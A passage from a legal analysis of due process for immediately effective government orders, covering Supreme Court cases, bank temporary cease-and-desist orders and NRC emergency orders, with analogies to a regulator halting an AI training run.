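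Justice William Brennan, joined by three others, focused more on the harm to a trainer's business. Even a short suspension can do permanent harm, because horse owners leave a suspended trainer at once so their horses can keep racing, and many never return. Brennan would therefore have required a full hearing before the suspension or immediately after it, while the trainer could still avoid most of the loss. He also doubted that the state had needed to act without a hearing, since it had waited 16 days and said it sometimes postponed suspensions.

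O'Brien had treated *Barchi* as almost the same case as Mallen's, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Barchi was likely to serve his whole penalty before the state had to prove its case, whereas Mallen still had a meaningful chance to be heard, and an early criminal trial would give him another. The two results look odd together because a regulator that stops a company for two weeks may have to provide a hearing within days, while one that stops it indefinitely, as the FDIC did with Mallen, may get more time, even though the indefinite order can do more damage. The first *Mallen* consideration should limit this, since a court that looks at the harm from each week of delay would allow less delay when that harm is large or permanent.

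### An arrest instead of an indictment

In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Mallen* to weaker evidence. Richard Homar was a police officer at East Stroudsburg University, a state institution in Pennsylvania. On 26 August 1992, state police arrested him in a drug raid at a family friend's home and charged him the same day with offences including a felony. The university immediately suspended him without pay.

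The Court unanimously held that Homar was not entitled to a prior hearing. Such a hearing would have served only to establish reasonable grounds for the suspension, and the arrest and charges had already done so. The Court admitted that an indictment would have been stronger evidence, but it still treated an arrest followed by formal charges as the judgment of "an independent third party". The state police and the university were both parts of Pennsylvania's government, so the accusers were independent only in the sense that they did not impose the suspension themselves, which is much less independence than a grand jury offers.

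In *Loudermill*, the Supreme Court had remarked that an employer who sees a hazard can suspend an employee with pay. The court of appeals read this to require a hearing before every suspension without pay, a rule that Homar did not try to defend, and ruled for him on that basis. The Supreme Court replied that paid suspension was only one way to handle the problem, and that the government did not owe paid leave to an employee facing a felony charge. It considered a short loss of pay relatively minor compared with losing the job, so long as a prompt hearing followed.

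Whether Homar's hearing had been prompt was a harder question. The charges were dismissed on 1 September. The university apparently learned of this the next day, but it kept him suspended and did not meet him until 18 September. Officials did not tell him at that meeting that the police had reported a confession, so he could not answer it. Five days later they demoted him to groundskeeper. He then read the police report and met the university's president, who upheld the demotion.

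In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the risk of a mistaken suspension "increased substantially" once the criminal charges against the university's employee were dropped. The wait of about 16 days was short compared with the 90 days in *Mallen*, but the university could no longer rely on the charges. The lower courts had not considered whether the wait was too long, so the Supreme Court sent that question back to the court of appeals. It follows that if the outside evidence for an order collapses after an agency issues it, the agency has to reconsider sooner than it otherwise would.

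### What counts as a timely hearing now?

The most recent of these decisions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), which concerned two cars that police seized in Alabama. In February 2019, police found marijuana and a loaded handgun in Halima Culley's car while her son was driving it. A few days later, police elsewhere in the state found methamphetamine in a car that Lena Sutton had lent to a friend. Within two weeks of each seizure, the state filed a civil forfeiture case, in which the government asks a court for permanent ownership of property linked to a crime. Both women got their cars back as innocent owners, Sutton after about 15 months and Culley after about 20.

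They argued that due process entitled them to an early preliminary hearing on whether the state could keep the cars while the forfeiture cases went on. By six votes to three, the Court disagreed. Due process required a timely forfeiture hearing and nothing in between. To decide whether that hearing is timely, courts use four factors from *United States v. $8,850* (1983), a case about cash that customs officers had seized:

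1. the length of the delay;
2. the reason for it;
3. whether the owner asserted their rights;
4. whether the delay harmed the owner's case.

The third factor hurt both women in the lower courts. Culley took six months to answer the state's complaint and another year to raise the defence that won her the car. Sutton did not appear at first. By the time they reached the Supreme Court, they had stopped arguing that their hearings were late, so the decision does not establish that 20 months is acceptable. But it suggests that a company should demand a hearing immediately, as Mallen did four days after the FDIC served its order, and should avoid asking for extensions.

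It is uncertain how much *Culley* helps an agency that stops a business activity. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion concerns the civil forfeiture of personal property and relies partly on statutes dating to 1789 that let customs officials hold ships and goods until trial. An agency that orders a company to stop working could not simply rely on that history. Alabama also let owners recover a seized car before the hearing by posting a bond for twice its value. Still, a government lawyer would cite the case to argue that one timely hearing is enough and that a company has no separate right to a quick preliminary one.

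The concurrence by Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, could matter more in the long run. Gorsuch wrote that the *Mathews* balancing test applies to disputes over government benefits, not to the government's taking of private property. In his account, due process originally required the government to win a trial before taking property, except in types of cases where history firmly supported an exception. If a majority adopted this view, an agency could no longer defend a summary stop order mainly by showing that its need for speed outweighed the company's loss. Gorsuch also observed that delay can help the government, because people who need their cars sometimes pay to settle even when they are innocent. A company with thousands of idle chips would feel similar pressure.

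### How far *Mallen* reaches

The FDIC removed Mallen from his bank. This was a serious loss for him, and O'Brien thought it could cause the bank extreme hardship, but the order did not require the bank to stop lending. Orders that bind a bank itself rest on other parts of the same statute. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed Mallen's salary, his position and a reputation that an indictment had already damaged. It did not consider what 90 days would mean for a company that had to halt its main activity while its staff and equipment sat idle and its competitors kept working.

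The deadlines also mattered. Because Congress had capped the wait, the Court could dismiss O'Brien's concern about endless delay and ask only whether the cap was too high. The 1966 statute and New York's racing law had no such cap, and both failed. An agency whose statute is silent could set deadlines in its regulations or in the order itself, but it should do so at the start. O'Brien refused to uphold the suspension when the FDIC offered a faster timetable after losing, and Richey thought that new regulations could not cure a statute under which Congress had clearly intended no hearing.

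Finally, the FDIC had a finding from an independent body, the grand jury. The police supplied one in *Gilbert*. They did not in *Barchi*, but the state had a laboratory result and had listened to the trainer before suspending him. No grand jury decides whether a training run is dangerous, so a regulator that wanted to rely on *Mallen* would need independent assurance from another source.

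## How do temporary cease-and-desist orders against banks work?

Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(c), which Congress enacted in 1966 and has since widened, a bank regulator can issue a temporary cease-and-desist order while its formal case against a bank is still pending. The order binds the bank as soon as it is served. The evidence comes from the regulator's own examiners, so no grand jury is needed. The bank's main protection is the right to ask a federal district court, within ten days, to set the order aside.

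### From the notice of charges to an injunction

A regulator can issue a temporary order only as part of an ordinary enforcement case. The current text of the statute is in the Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*, which is named after another power in the same section.

The case starts when the regulator serves a notice of charges. It may do this if it believes that a bank, or a person connected with it such as a director, has broken the law or engaged in an "unsafe or unsound practice", which roughly means running the bank in an abnormally risky way. It may also act if it has reasonable cause to believe that the bank is about to do either. The notice must state the facts and set a hearing 30 to 60 days later, although the bank can ask for a different date.

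If the agency finds after the hearing that the charges are true, it issues an ordinary cease-and-desist order, which takes effect 30 days after service. A bank that contests the case therefore has at least two months between the notice and the day it must comply.

To skip that wait, the regulator must make a further finding. It has to determine that the conduct described in the notice is likely to do at least one of the following before the case ends:

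- make the bank insolvent;
- significantly dissipate its assets or earnings;
- weaken its condition;
- otherwise prejudice the interests of its depositors.

The original bill said "could cause", but a Senate committee changed the wording to "likely" because it wanted a reasonable possibility of harm, not merely a theoretical one. The regulator must also find that the harm is likely to occur before the ordinary case would finish, a time limit similar to the one in the mining statute in *Hodel*. But the "weaken its condition" standard is easy to meet, because almost any loss weakens a bank.

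A temporary order can require action as well as forbid it. The regulator can make a bank repay money, stop growing, limit its activities, sell a loan, cancel contracts or hire qualified staff. The order has no maximum number of days under the statute and stays in force until the agency drops the charges, a final order takes effect or a court intervenes.

The bank has ten days after being served to ask the district court where it has its home office, or the one in Washington, D.C., for an injunction that sets aside, limits or suspends the order until the agency's case is over. If the bank disobeys the order, or threatens to, the regulator can ask a district court under section 1818(d) for an injunction enforcing it. If the court finds disobedience, the statute makes it "the duty of the court" to issue the injunction.

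Disobeying an order can also lead to a fine. Before adjustment for inflation, the basic penalty is up to $5,000 a day. For a bank that knowingly disobeys and causes a substantial loss, it rises to $1 million a day or 1% of the bank's assets, whichever is less. The basic penalty would do little to deter a company with a large training run under way, so a regulator would depend on the injunction.

| | Ordinary order | Temporary order | Temporary order about records |
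|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must find | A violation or unsafe practice, after a hearing | Likely harm before the case ends | Records too poor to judge the bank's condition |
| When it takes effect | 30 days after service | On service | On service |
| When it ends | When the agency or a court ends it | When the agency drops the charges, a final order takes effect or a court intervenes | When the case ends, the records are accurate or a court intervenes |
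| Where the bank can go | Court of appeals, within 30 days | District court, within 10 days | District court, within 10 days |

Congress required a delay before some emergency banking orders take effect. When the FDIC temporarily suspends deposit insurance for a bank with no tangible capital, the suspension cannot start until at least ten days after service, and the bank can go to court during that time. The delay makes sense because news that a bank's new deposits are uninsured could make the bank fail before a judge reviewed the case.

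### When the records are missing

A regulator cannot show that a bank is heading for insolvency if it cannot tell from the books what the bank owns, so section 1818(c)(3) provides a separate ground for a temporary order. The notice of charges must explain, from particular facts, that the books and records are so incomplete or inaccurate that the regulator cannot determine through normal supervision either the bank's financial condition or the details or purpose of a transaction that may materially affect it. The regulator can then order the bank to stop any activity that helped cause the bad records, or to correct them.

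The regulator can issue this order without finding that anyone is about to lose money. The order ends as soon as the regulator determines that the bank's records are accurate, even if the rest of the case continues.

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a bank's books would be its training logs, which record what happened during a run, and its evaluations, which test what the model can do. Without them, an official could not tell whether the run was dangerous. A statute modelled on section 1818(c)(3) would let the official halt the unrecorded part of the run until the developer had restored its logging or carried out the tests. This would suit a regulator who has to act quickly, because showing that a required test result is missing is much easier, and less prone to error, than showing that a model is dangerous.

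The comparison has limits. Banks already have to keep books, and examiners visit them regularly, so everyone has a fair idea of what complete records look like. A developer's records can be legally "incomplete" only if an earlier rule says which logs and tests it must have. Missing records are also harder for a developer to restore. A bank's staff can often reconstruct a loan from contracts and payments, but a developer that never ran a required test would have to run it, possibly on the same computers that the order had switched off. A sensible order would therefore leave enough of them on for testing.

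Complete accounts usually reveal whether a bank is solvent, but even a full set of evaluations might miss a dangerous ability in an AI system. A regulator that issues an order because records are missing doesn't know whether there is a problem, and that is not obviously an emergency. For banks, the case for urgency is plausible because a bank that hides its losses can fail quickly and leave the deposit insurer to pay. An AI regulator would need to explain what could go wrong during the days it would take to run the tests.

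### An order to pay $21 million by noon

Bank regulators have used temporary orders both to restrain banks and to secure money from former executives. The leading case is *Spiegel v. Ryan* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Thomas Spiegel had run Columbia Savings and Loan Association in Beverly Hills. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which Congress created in 1989 to supervise savings institutions, investigated him for about seven months. It alleged that he had made Columbia lend $28 million to a personal friend without adequate collateral and buy him four condominiums, a jet and a collection of 100 guns. Shortly after he left, Columbia was insolvent by $215 million.

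On 5 July 1990 the OTS served its notice of charges, with a hearing set for 4 September. Also on 5 July, it ordered Spiegel to provide about $21 million by noon the next day, in cash, in escrow or through a bond or letter of credit. He sued on 6 July, and a district court permanently blocked the order.

The Ninth Circuit reversed. Spiegel argued that a temporary order could only prevent future harm, while restitution makes up for past harm. The court replied that securing the money now would also stop him from spending or hiding assets that might belong to Columbia, and that the statute expressly allowed an order to require restitution.

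On due process, the court assumed that the order deprived Spiegel of property, then applied the three *Fuentes* conditions and *Mallen*'s requirement of "substantial assurance" that the action was not baseless. It found that protecting savings institutions and the public money that insured their deposits was important, and that the risk that Spiegel would move his assets justified speed. It also found the statute's standards about as specific as those in *Mallen* and *Fahey*, and acceptable "given the industry involved" and how heavily the government regulated it. An AI developer could argue that its industry has no comparable background of regulation to make vague words precise.

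Spiegel's best argument was that *Mallen* required a check from outside the agency. The FDIC had relied on a grand jury in that case, while the OTS had relied only on itself. The court rejected the argument, noting that the officials in *North American Cold Storage*, *Fahey* and *Ewing* had also acted without an outside check. It found enough assurance in the statutory requirements, the decision by the head of an expert agency, and the detailed findings from a long investigation, which the OTS had submitted under penalty of perjury. The ruling helps regulators that have no grand jury to rely on, although an official who acts within hours of an alarm will not have seven months of findings.

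The ruling is weaker on this point because two of the three judges wrote separately about it. Judge Pamela Rymer, joined by Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall, thought the court did not need to decide whether an outside check was necessary, since Spiegel could get full judicial review during the ten-day window. In Rymer's view, the order was "effective" at once but not "enforceable" until the ten days had passed.

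That distinction is hard to reconcile with the statute, which sets no waiting period before a regulator may ask for an injunction. The OTS order also threatened Spiegel with penalties that grew daily. But the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, repeated the distinction the following year. If the distinction is right, an official who wants a company's computers shut off by midnight would have a serious problem, because a regulator cannot count on a court to compel obedience before the tenth day.

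The judges also disagreed about what happens to someone who misses the deadline to sue. Rymer thought the court would then have to enforce the order without examining its substance. The majority wrote in a footnote that some review must remain even then. The court didn't have to settle the question because Spiegel had sued in time. It held only that the OTS could issue such an order before a hearing, and sent the case back for the district court to consider whether $21 million was justified.

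### What does the judge check?

The statute does not specify how closely a district court should examine a temporary order. The Fifth Circuit gave the most detailed answer in *Parker v. Ryan* (1992). Tommy Parker was a former director and officer of Mississippi Savings Bank, which the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had closed in May 1990. The OTS's *Temporary Order to Cease and Desist* (1990), dated 16 November, alleged that he and others had committed the bank to buying millions of dollars of poor-quality used-car loans, paid themselves improper dividends, and charged the bank for a three-day trip to Belize that included at least 136 alcoholic drinks. The order also cited evidence that Parker had removed a briefcase full of documents around the day the bank closed.

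The order gave Parker until noon on 26 November to provide security of $13,842,009. It also restricted his spending, with an exception for hardship. The agency said he had last reported a net worth of a little over $1.5 million, about one-ninth of the security it demanded. Parker sued on the day of the deadline. The OTS later accepted that he could not pay, and the final figure was $100,000.

In March 1991 the district court granted the OTS an injunction enforcing the order, without hearing witnesses or letting Parker demand documents. He appealed, arguing that the judge had approved the agency's decision without scrutinizing it.

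Judge Edith Jones, writing for the Fifth Circuit, called these orders "astonishingly broad" but ruled against the challenger. A district court should check that the order has a factual and legal basis and stays within the agency's powers, but it should not decide the whole case afresh, because the agency will hold a full hearing later. The agency must present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to succeed if nobody rebuts it, and support it with a sworn statement of specific facts. The Office of Thrift Supervision had provided a 35-page notice and a 20-page order, and the supervisor responsible for examining the bank had confirmed both under penalty of perjury.

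Parker had filed many papers but had never denied the facts. Jones wrote that detailed allegations of this kind are ordinarily "either simply right or wrong", and a sworn denial could have led to further consideration by the agency or to a prompt hearing on the disputed point. This makes sense for dividends and loans, because a bank's former director can be expected to know the truth about them, but it works less well for predictions. If an official swore that a model would soon be able to help attack a power grid and the developer's chief scientist swore that it would not, the judge would have a real dispute to resolve, and *Parker* suggests that the developer should get a short hearing.

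Seven years earlier, in *Anonymous v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1985), Judge Harold Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had examined an agency's reasons much more closely. The FDIC had suspended a banker whom it linked to bad loans. It acted under section 1818(e), which lets a regulator remove someone from banking while it pursues a misconduct case. Such a suspension is similar in design to a temporary cease-and-desist order. It takes effect when served, and the banker has ten days to ask a court for a stay.

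The FDIC examined the bank in March 1985 but waited until 5 August to suspend the man from every federally insured bank in the country. Greene temporarily stayed the order on 22 August. The FDIC had not explained why it needed an immediate suspension when it could have used a temporary cease-and-desist order or waited for the ordinary proceedings to end. The agency seemed to have no criteria for choosing between emergency and ordinary orders, so Greene suggested that it adopt some to guide its officials and give courts something to review.

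The FDIC issued a narrower order in September, but its reasons still largely repeated the words of the statute. Greene blocked it in October. He applied the traditional test for a preliminary injunction, considering whether the person suing was likely to win, whether they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, whether an injunction would harm others, and what the public interest required. The banker had played at most a small part in two or three troubled loans, and the FDIC had not accused him of dishonesty. The FDIC's five-month delay also made the emergency hard to believe. It estimated that even an expedited proceeding would take 9 to 12 months, so the interim suspension could have ended his career. Temporary cease-and-desist orders have no fixed end date either, and if a company had to stop training for 9 to 12 months, its model would probably be out of date.

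Three years later the Supreme Court was more forgiving in *Mallen*, where the FDIC had also done little more than repeat the statute. But Mallen was under indictment, and the Court was deciding what the Constitution required, while Greene was deciding whether the FDIC had met a stricter statutory requirement that the suspension be necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. An agency that explains in writing why the ordinary process is too slow should satisfy either approach.

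Banks have occasionally won under section 1818(c) itself. Mondaq's *Enforcement Update FDIC Loses a Round* describes a temporary order against Advanta Bank, whose parent company had filed for bankruptcy in late 2009. The FDIC feared that money would flow from the bank to its affiliates and issued the order after the bank refused to consent to an ordinary one. A magistrate judge in Washington set the temporary order aside in February 2010. The statute required the unsafe practice to be the likely cause of the loss, but the bank was losing assets mainly because it was closing down and repaying depositors, as the FDIC had urged. The judge also thought the FDIC could have acted sooner.

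In *Bank St. Croix v. Federal Deposit Ins. Corp.* (1991), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held a hearing and refused a Wisconsin bank's request for a restraining order against the FDIC.

According to Mondaq, regulators rarely issue temporary orders, partly because they face a heavy burden of proof when an order takes effect immediately. But *Parker* suggests that the burden is fairly light, at least for an agency that has done a thorough examination. Temporary orders may be rare more because banks consent to orders. The FDIC asked Advanta Bank to agree to an order before it imposed one, and a bank that depends on its regulator's goodwill has good reason to agree.

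### No other way into court

Section 1818(i) generally bars suits by a bank that has missed the ten-day window or wants to sue before an order arrives. Except where the statute provides for review, "no court shall have jurisdiction" to interfere with a regulator's notice or order, by injunction or otherwise. The main exceptions are the ten-day application and a petition to a court of appeals within 30 days of a final order. Filing that petition does not suspend the order unless the court orders it.

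In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System v. DLG Financial Corp* (1994), the Fifth Circuit held that section 1818(i) barred Daniel De La Garza and his company from seeking an injunction against the Federal Reserve, even though no proceeding had begun when they sued. The company had bought two unpaid promissory notes from a bank acting for the FDIC. The notes came with voting rights over another bank's shares, and the Federal Reserve's Dallas branch told the company that it appeared to have taken control of that bank without permission. De La Garza and his company sued in October 1992, a year before the Federal Reserve brought any charges. They argued that the Federal Reserve was exceeding its legal authority, but the court held that this did not lift the bar, because the Supreme Court had rejected such an exception in 1991. Their $25 million claim for the taking of their property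 belonged in a different court.

The second half of the case concerned a quicker statutory procedure, which let the Federal Reserve ask a judge to freeze De La Garza's assets to secure $1 million in penalties. De La Garza was under indictment for misapplying an insurance company's assets and had sent the proceeds of the notes to a company his wife ran. The judge froze all his assets ex parte on 1 November 1993, heard both sides two days later, and replaced the freeze with a $1 million claim on three properties. The Fifth Circuit upheld this under both *Mallen* and *Mathews*. It accepted that the risk of error was substantial, but it thought the evidence that De La Garza might hide the money justified acting before a hearing, and the hearing had come quickly. The court still said it "hardly makes one proud of his government" that one federal agency had sold the notes and another had then demanded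 a fine equal to the profit.

The jurisdictional bar was still blocking lawsuits in 2025. On 3 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2025) refused CBW Bank's request for an injunction against an FDIC enforcement proceeding. The dispute concerned a penalty rather than a temporary order, but the same bar applied because Congress had removed the court's jurisdiction except in specified circumstances, none of which were present.

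### A copy for housing finance

Congress has used the same design outside ordinary banking. Under 12 U.S.C. 4632, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency can issue temporary orders against the institutions it supervises, such as the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Incomplete records are a separate ground for issuing an order. The order takes effect on service, and the institution has ten days to challenge it, which it must do in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

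Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have no depositors, so Congress left prejudice to depositors out of the list of harms. But it kept a line that lets the director order action to remedy "such insolvency, dissipation, condition, or prejudice", although the provision mentions no prejudice before that point. A legislature that adapted the banking statute for AI developers would have to change more. The harms in section 1818(c) are mostly financial losses to the institution and the people whose money it holds, whereas an order to halt a training run would usually be meant to protect people who have no dealings with the developer.

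## How do immediately effective nuclear orders work?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses nuclear reactors and many uses of radioactive material. Its immediately effective orders take effect when issued and stay in force while the recipient challenges them. The recipient normally brings the challenge first to judges who work for the NRC, and a ruling in the recipient's favor has no effect until the agency's commissioners agree. By contrast, a bank under a temporary cease-and-desist order can go to a federal judge within ten days.

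### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a report that control room operators at the Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric Company, to stop producing power. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the company had 36 hours to shut down Unit 3. Unit 2 was already off for refuelling.

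Victor Stello, the agency's executive director for operations, issued the order. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the commissioners that investigators had confirmed the reports early in their inquiry, before the order went out. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, gives his reasons. He wrote that the company knew or should have known that its operators were unwilling or unable to follow the rules, and that it had failed to fix this. The NRC therefore "lacks reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. He did not say that anything was wrong with the reactor. The company already had a poor record, and an NRC chronology lists a $200,000 penalty in June 1986 for withdrawing a control rod out of sequence.

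Under this reasoning, the agency has to show only that it has good grounds for losing confidence in the company, not that an accident is likely. That standard suits an industry in which nobody may run a reactor without first satisfying the NRC that they can do so safely. Where an activity needs no licence, the regulator would probably have to show the danger itself.

The order took a week to issue and lasted just over two years. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the commissioners voted 3–0 to lift it in April 1989, and that 33 operators had slept or neglected their duties.

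### What the order must contain

The procedure is in an NRC regulation, 10 CFR *§ 2.202 Orders*. The current text allows the agency to issue an order to a licence holder or to anyone else within its jurisdiction, including an individual employee. The regulation gives this power to "the Commission", but senior staff usually exercise it, as Stello did.

The order must allege either violations or "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that justify the action. It must also specify what the recipient has to do, which issues a hearing would cover and when the order takes effect. It can take effect immediately if the NRC gives reasons and makes one of two findings:

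1. the public health, safety or interest requires it;
2. the violation, or the conduct that caused it, was wilful.

The second finding, that the violation was wilful, does not require urgency. The violation may have ended years ago, in which case it is hard to see why the agency could not hear the person first. The APA's licensing provision has a similar exception for wilfulness, but a statute cannot lower the constitutional minimum, and *Fuentes* required "a special need for very prompt action". The NRC's best answer is that it cannot watch every control room and has to rely on people's honesty, so someone who has deliberately broken the rules remains a risk. That argument is persuasive for a person who still runs a reactor, but much less so for one who has left the industry.

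The NRC amended the regulation on 30 March 2026 to add references to part 53, a newer set of reactor licensing rules, but did not change the procedure for challenging an immediately effective order.

### Two ways to object

The recipient normally has 20 days to answer the order in writing and under oath, admitting or denying each allegation. In the answer, the recipient can demand a hearing on whether the order was justified. The recipient can also file a motion to set aside the order's immediate effectiveness, with the answer or earlier. The motion must give specific reasons and include affidavits or other evidence.

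| | Motion to set aside immediate effectiveness | Hearing on the order itself |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there adequate evidence for the order and for its immediate effect? | Should the order stand? |
| Evidence | Mostly written, with no subpoenas or discovery | Full testimony and cross-examination |
| Timing | Staff reply within 5 days; NRC's target for a ruling is 15 days | "Expeditiously", but the judges can postpone it for good cause |
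| Status of the order meanwhile | In force | In force |

The motion usually goes to a three-member board drawn from a panel that, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*, includes lawyers, nuclear physicists, engineers and economists. The NRC employs the board members, but the staff who issued the order appear before them as a party. This separation partly satisfies the rule in *Goldberg* that nobody should judge their own decision. A scientist on the board also helps when the dispute is technical.

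The board cannot suspend the order at any time, including while it considers the motion. If the board upholds immediate effectiveness, its ruling is the agency's final decision on that issue, and the recipient can seek review in a federal court of appeals. If the board sets immediate effectiveness aside, the ruling goes to the commissioners and has no effect until they act, and the regulation sets no deadline for them to do so.

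### What counts as adequate evidence?

The board must uphold an order's immediate effectiveness if it finds adequate evidence to support it. The NRC's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990) proposed this standard and modelled it on probable cause, the standard for arresting someone. Evidence is adequate if the staff has reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that the charges are true or that the order is necessary to protect the public.

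A licensing board turned this into a two-part test in a 2005 case about the company Safety Light. The staff needs adequate evidence both that the recipient violated a requirement and that the violation was wilful or posed a risk requiring immediate action. The evidence must be "reliable, probative, and substantial", but it need not show that the violation was more likely than not.

An order fails the test if it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". At Peach Bottom, a single uncorroborated report of sleeping operators might have been only an allegation, but it was much stronger once investigators confirmed it. An error could be as simple as blaming one company for another's equipment.

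The 1990 proposal made the standard even easier for the staff to meet. An affidavit from a knowledgeable official could be enough, even if the official had seen nothing first-hand. The board was not to balance the two sides' evidence, and it had to draw every inference in the staff's favour. The NRC cited court decisions on suspending firms from bidding for government contracts. Those decisions are fairly weak support for shutting down a business, because a firm that cannot bid for new federal work can still serve its other customers.

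The standard does require the agency to have adequate evidence when it issues an order, even if it acts within hours. In *Advanced Medical Systems* (1994), the commissioners held that the staff may defend an order with evidence that the order did not mention, but may not issue one in the hope of finding enough evidence later.

### From the 1990 proposal to the 2015 rule

Nuclear regulators have been able to make orders immediately effective since 1962, but for thirty years no rule required them to hear challenges quickly. In July 1990 the NRC proposed the separate motion and the 15-day target. It wrote that public safety "must be held paramount over any conflicting private interests", but that fairness required it to accommodate recipients where it safely could. It adopted the procedure in May 1992, acknowledging that people might lose their jobs while they contested an order.

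The next revision resulted from the case of David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In January 2006 the NRC banned him from the industry for five years, with immediate effect, for helping to give it information that he allegedly knew was false. Geisen never challenged the immediate effect, but Michael Farrar, one of the judges in his case, pointed out in 2009 that the regulation seemed to require the target of an order to prove within 20 days that the order was baseless.

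The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) settled who bears the burden of proof by splitting it. The recipient has the burden of going forward, so it must start the challenge and produce some evidence that the order lacks an adequate basis. The staff has the burden of persuasion, so it loses if the board is still unconvinced at the end. The NRC called this a clarification, and the 1990 proposal had already divided the burden this way.

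The 2015 rule also confirmed that a board can hear live witnesses, with cross-examination, if that would help it decide the motion. Either side can ask for live testimony, but neither can use subpoenas to compel witnesses or discovery to obtain the other side's documents. These limits keep the proceeding short, but they affect the recipient more because the staff has usually finished much of its investigation before issuing the order.

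Two industry bodies, the Nuclear Energy Institute and STARS Alliance, told the NRC that the procedure was unfair. They wanted the agency to:

- issue immediately effective orders less often and explain them in more detail;
- give recipients its investigation report and all its evidence;
- define adequate evidence more fully;
- stop treating wilfulness alone as a sufficient ground;
- reply to every motion in writing, so that the staff could not "ambush" the recipient at a hearing;
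- let a ruling against the staff take effect at once, unless the commissioners granted a stay.

The NRC rejected all of these changes. It said that most of them went beyond a rule meant only to clarify existing practice, and that the two groups could petition for a separate rulemaking. Boards already had the power to keep a hearing fair, and witnesses could already refuse to incriminate themselves. The NRC responded to the risk of an ambush by saying that knowing the staff's response in advance should make little difference to a witness who was telling the whole truth. This misses much of the point of notice, because a truthful witness who knows what the staff will argue can look for the document or colleague that proves the staff wrong.

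### The ban on Joseph Shea

Joseph Shea was a vice president of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility that runs nuclear plants. He placed a manager, Beth Wetzel, on leave and later had her dismissed. Wetzel had complained that her supervisor used company procedures to retaliate against staff. The supervisor had accused Wetzel and four others of harassment. NRC rules forbid nuclear licence holders from punishing employees for raising safety concerns, and the agency's investigators concluded that Wetzel's complaints were part of the reason for her dismissal.

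On 24 August 2020 the NRC's enforcement office banned Joseph Shea from all NRC-licensed work for five years, with immediate effect. Its order, *In the Matter of Joseph Shea*, accused him of deliberate misconduct. TVA moved him to a job unrelated to its nuclear licences. *Joseph Shea's Motion to Set Aside the Immediate Effectiveness of an Order* (Walsh, Lepre and Leidich, 2020) asked for a hearing and for an end to the immediate ban. The board heard argument on 16 October, according to the law firm newsletter *Nuclear Employer Alert*.

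| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2020 | The ban takes effect | 0 |
| 22 September | Shea files his motion | 29 |
| 28 September | The staff replies | 35 |
| 16 October | The board hears argument | 53 |
| 3 November | The board rules for Shea | 71 |
| 15 January 2021 | The commissioners affirm the ruling | 144 |
| 22 January | The staff withdraws the order | 151 |

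The charge was hard to prove, because deliberate misconduct requires the person to know that their action will make the company break the rules. Before dismissing Wetzel, Shea had consulted TVA's lawyers, who concluded that she had violated company policy. He had also consulted an internal review board, which found that TVA could dismiss her for legitimate reasons. The NRC staff argued that he had used these reviews as cover and said it would show at the full hearing that the lawyers' investigation was not independent.

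In the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Granting Motion to Set Aside the Immediate Effectiveness)* (2020), two of the three judges ruled for Shea. They held that a promise to produce evidence later was not evidence, and that without that evidence the staff had only "mere suspicion" about what Shea knew.

Judge William Froehlich dissented. He thought it was enough that Shea understood the rule against retaliation and had dismissed Wetzel partly because of her complaints. The staff had submitted affidavits from two agents and a report containing sworn statements from more than twenty people, and Froehlich thought the majority was weighing this evidence too early. He also worried about how lifting the ban would affect TVA's workplace, since, according to the order, other employees feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns. The 1990 proposal supports his view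 to some extent, because under it boards would draw every inference in the staff's favour.

The commissioners sided with the majority. They agreed that adequate evidence is a low standard but held that the staff must meet it for every element of the charge. Evidence that Shea had retaliated against Wetzel did not show that Shea knew he was breaking the rules. An agency that needs to act quickly would therefore do better to rely on a demonstrable hazard than on a charge that depends on someone's state of mind.

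Shea won, but the board took six weeks to rule on his motion, well over the 15-day target. Its ruling then had no effect for another 73 days while the commissioners reviewed it. The industry groups had asked the NRC in 2014 to remove that delay. Shea also said he learned only from the staff's reply that a member of the internal review board had concerns about the dismissal, so the groups' request for earlier access to the evidence had some merit too.

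The staff failed the first part of the test, so nobody had to decide whether the ban was urgent. According to the NRC's (2020) letter to Shea, its investigators finished on 21 January 2020, seven months before the order. Judge Greene had treated a five-month delay as a reason to doubt a bank regulator's claim of an emergency, and a court might well have doubted the ban's urgency too.

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board rejected Shea's separate due process claim in a footnote. It reasoned that public safety outweighs an individual's right to employment and that the regulation allowed him to contest the immediate ban, as he had done. It did not analyze the *Mathews* factors, and its view would not bind a court.

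The board closed the case on 28 January 2021, so it never decided whether Shea had done what the staff alleged. A parallel case against TVA ended similarly. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Granting Joint Motion for Termination)* (2021) records that the staff withdrew its violation notice and penalty in November 2021, after losing part of the case.

### How long can the full hearing wait?

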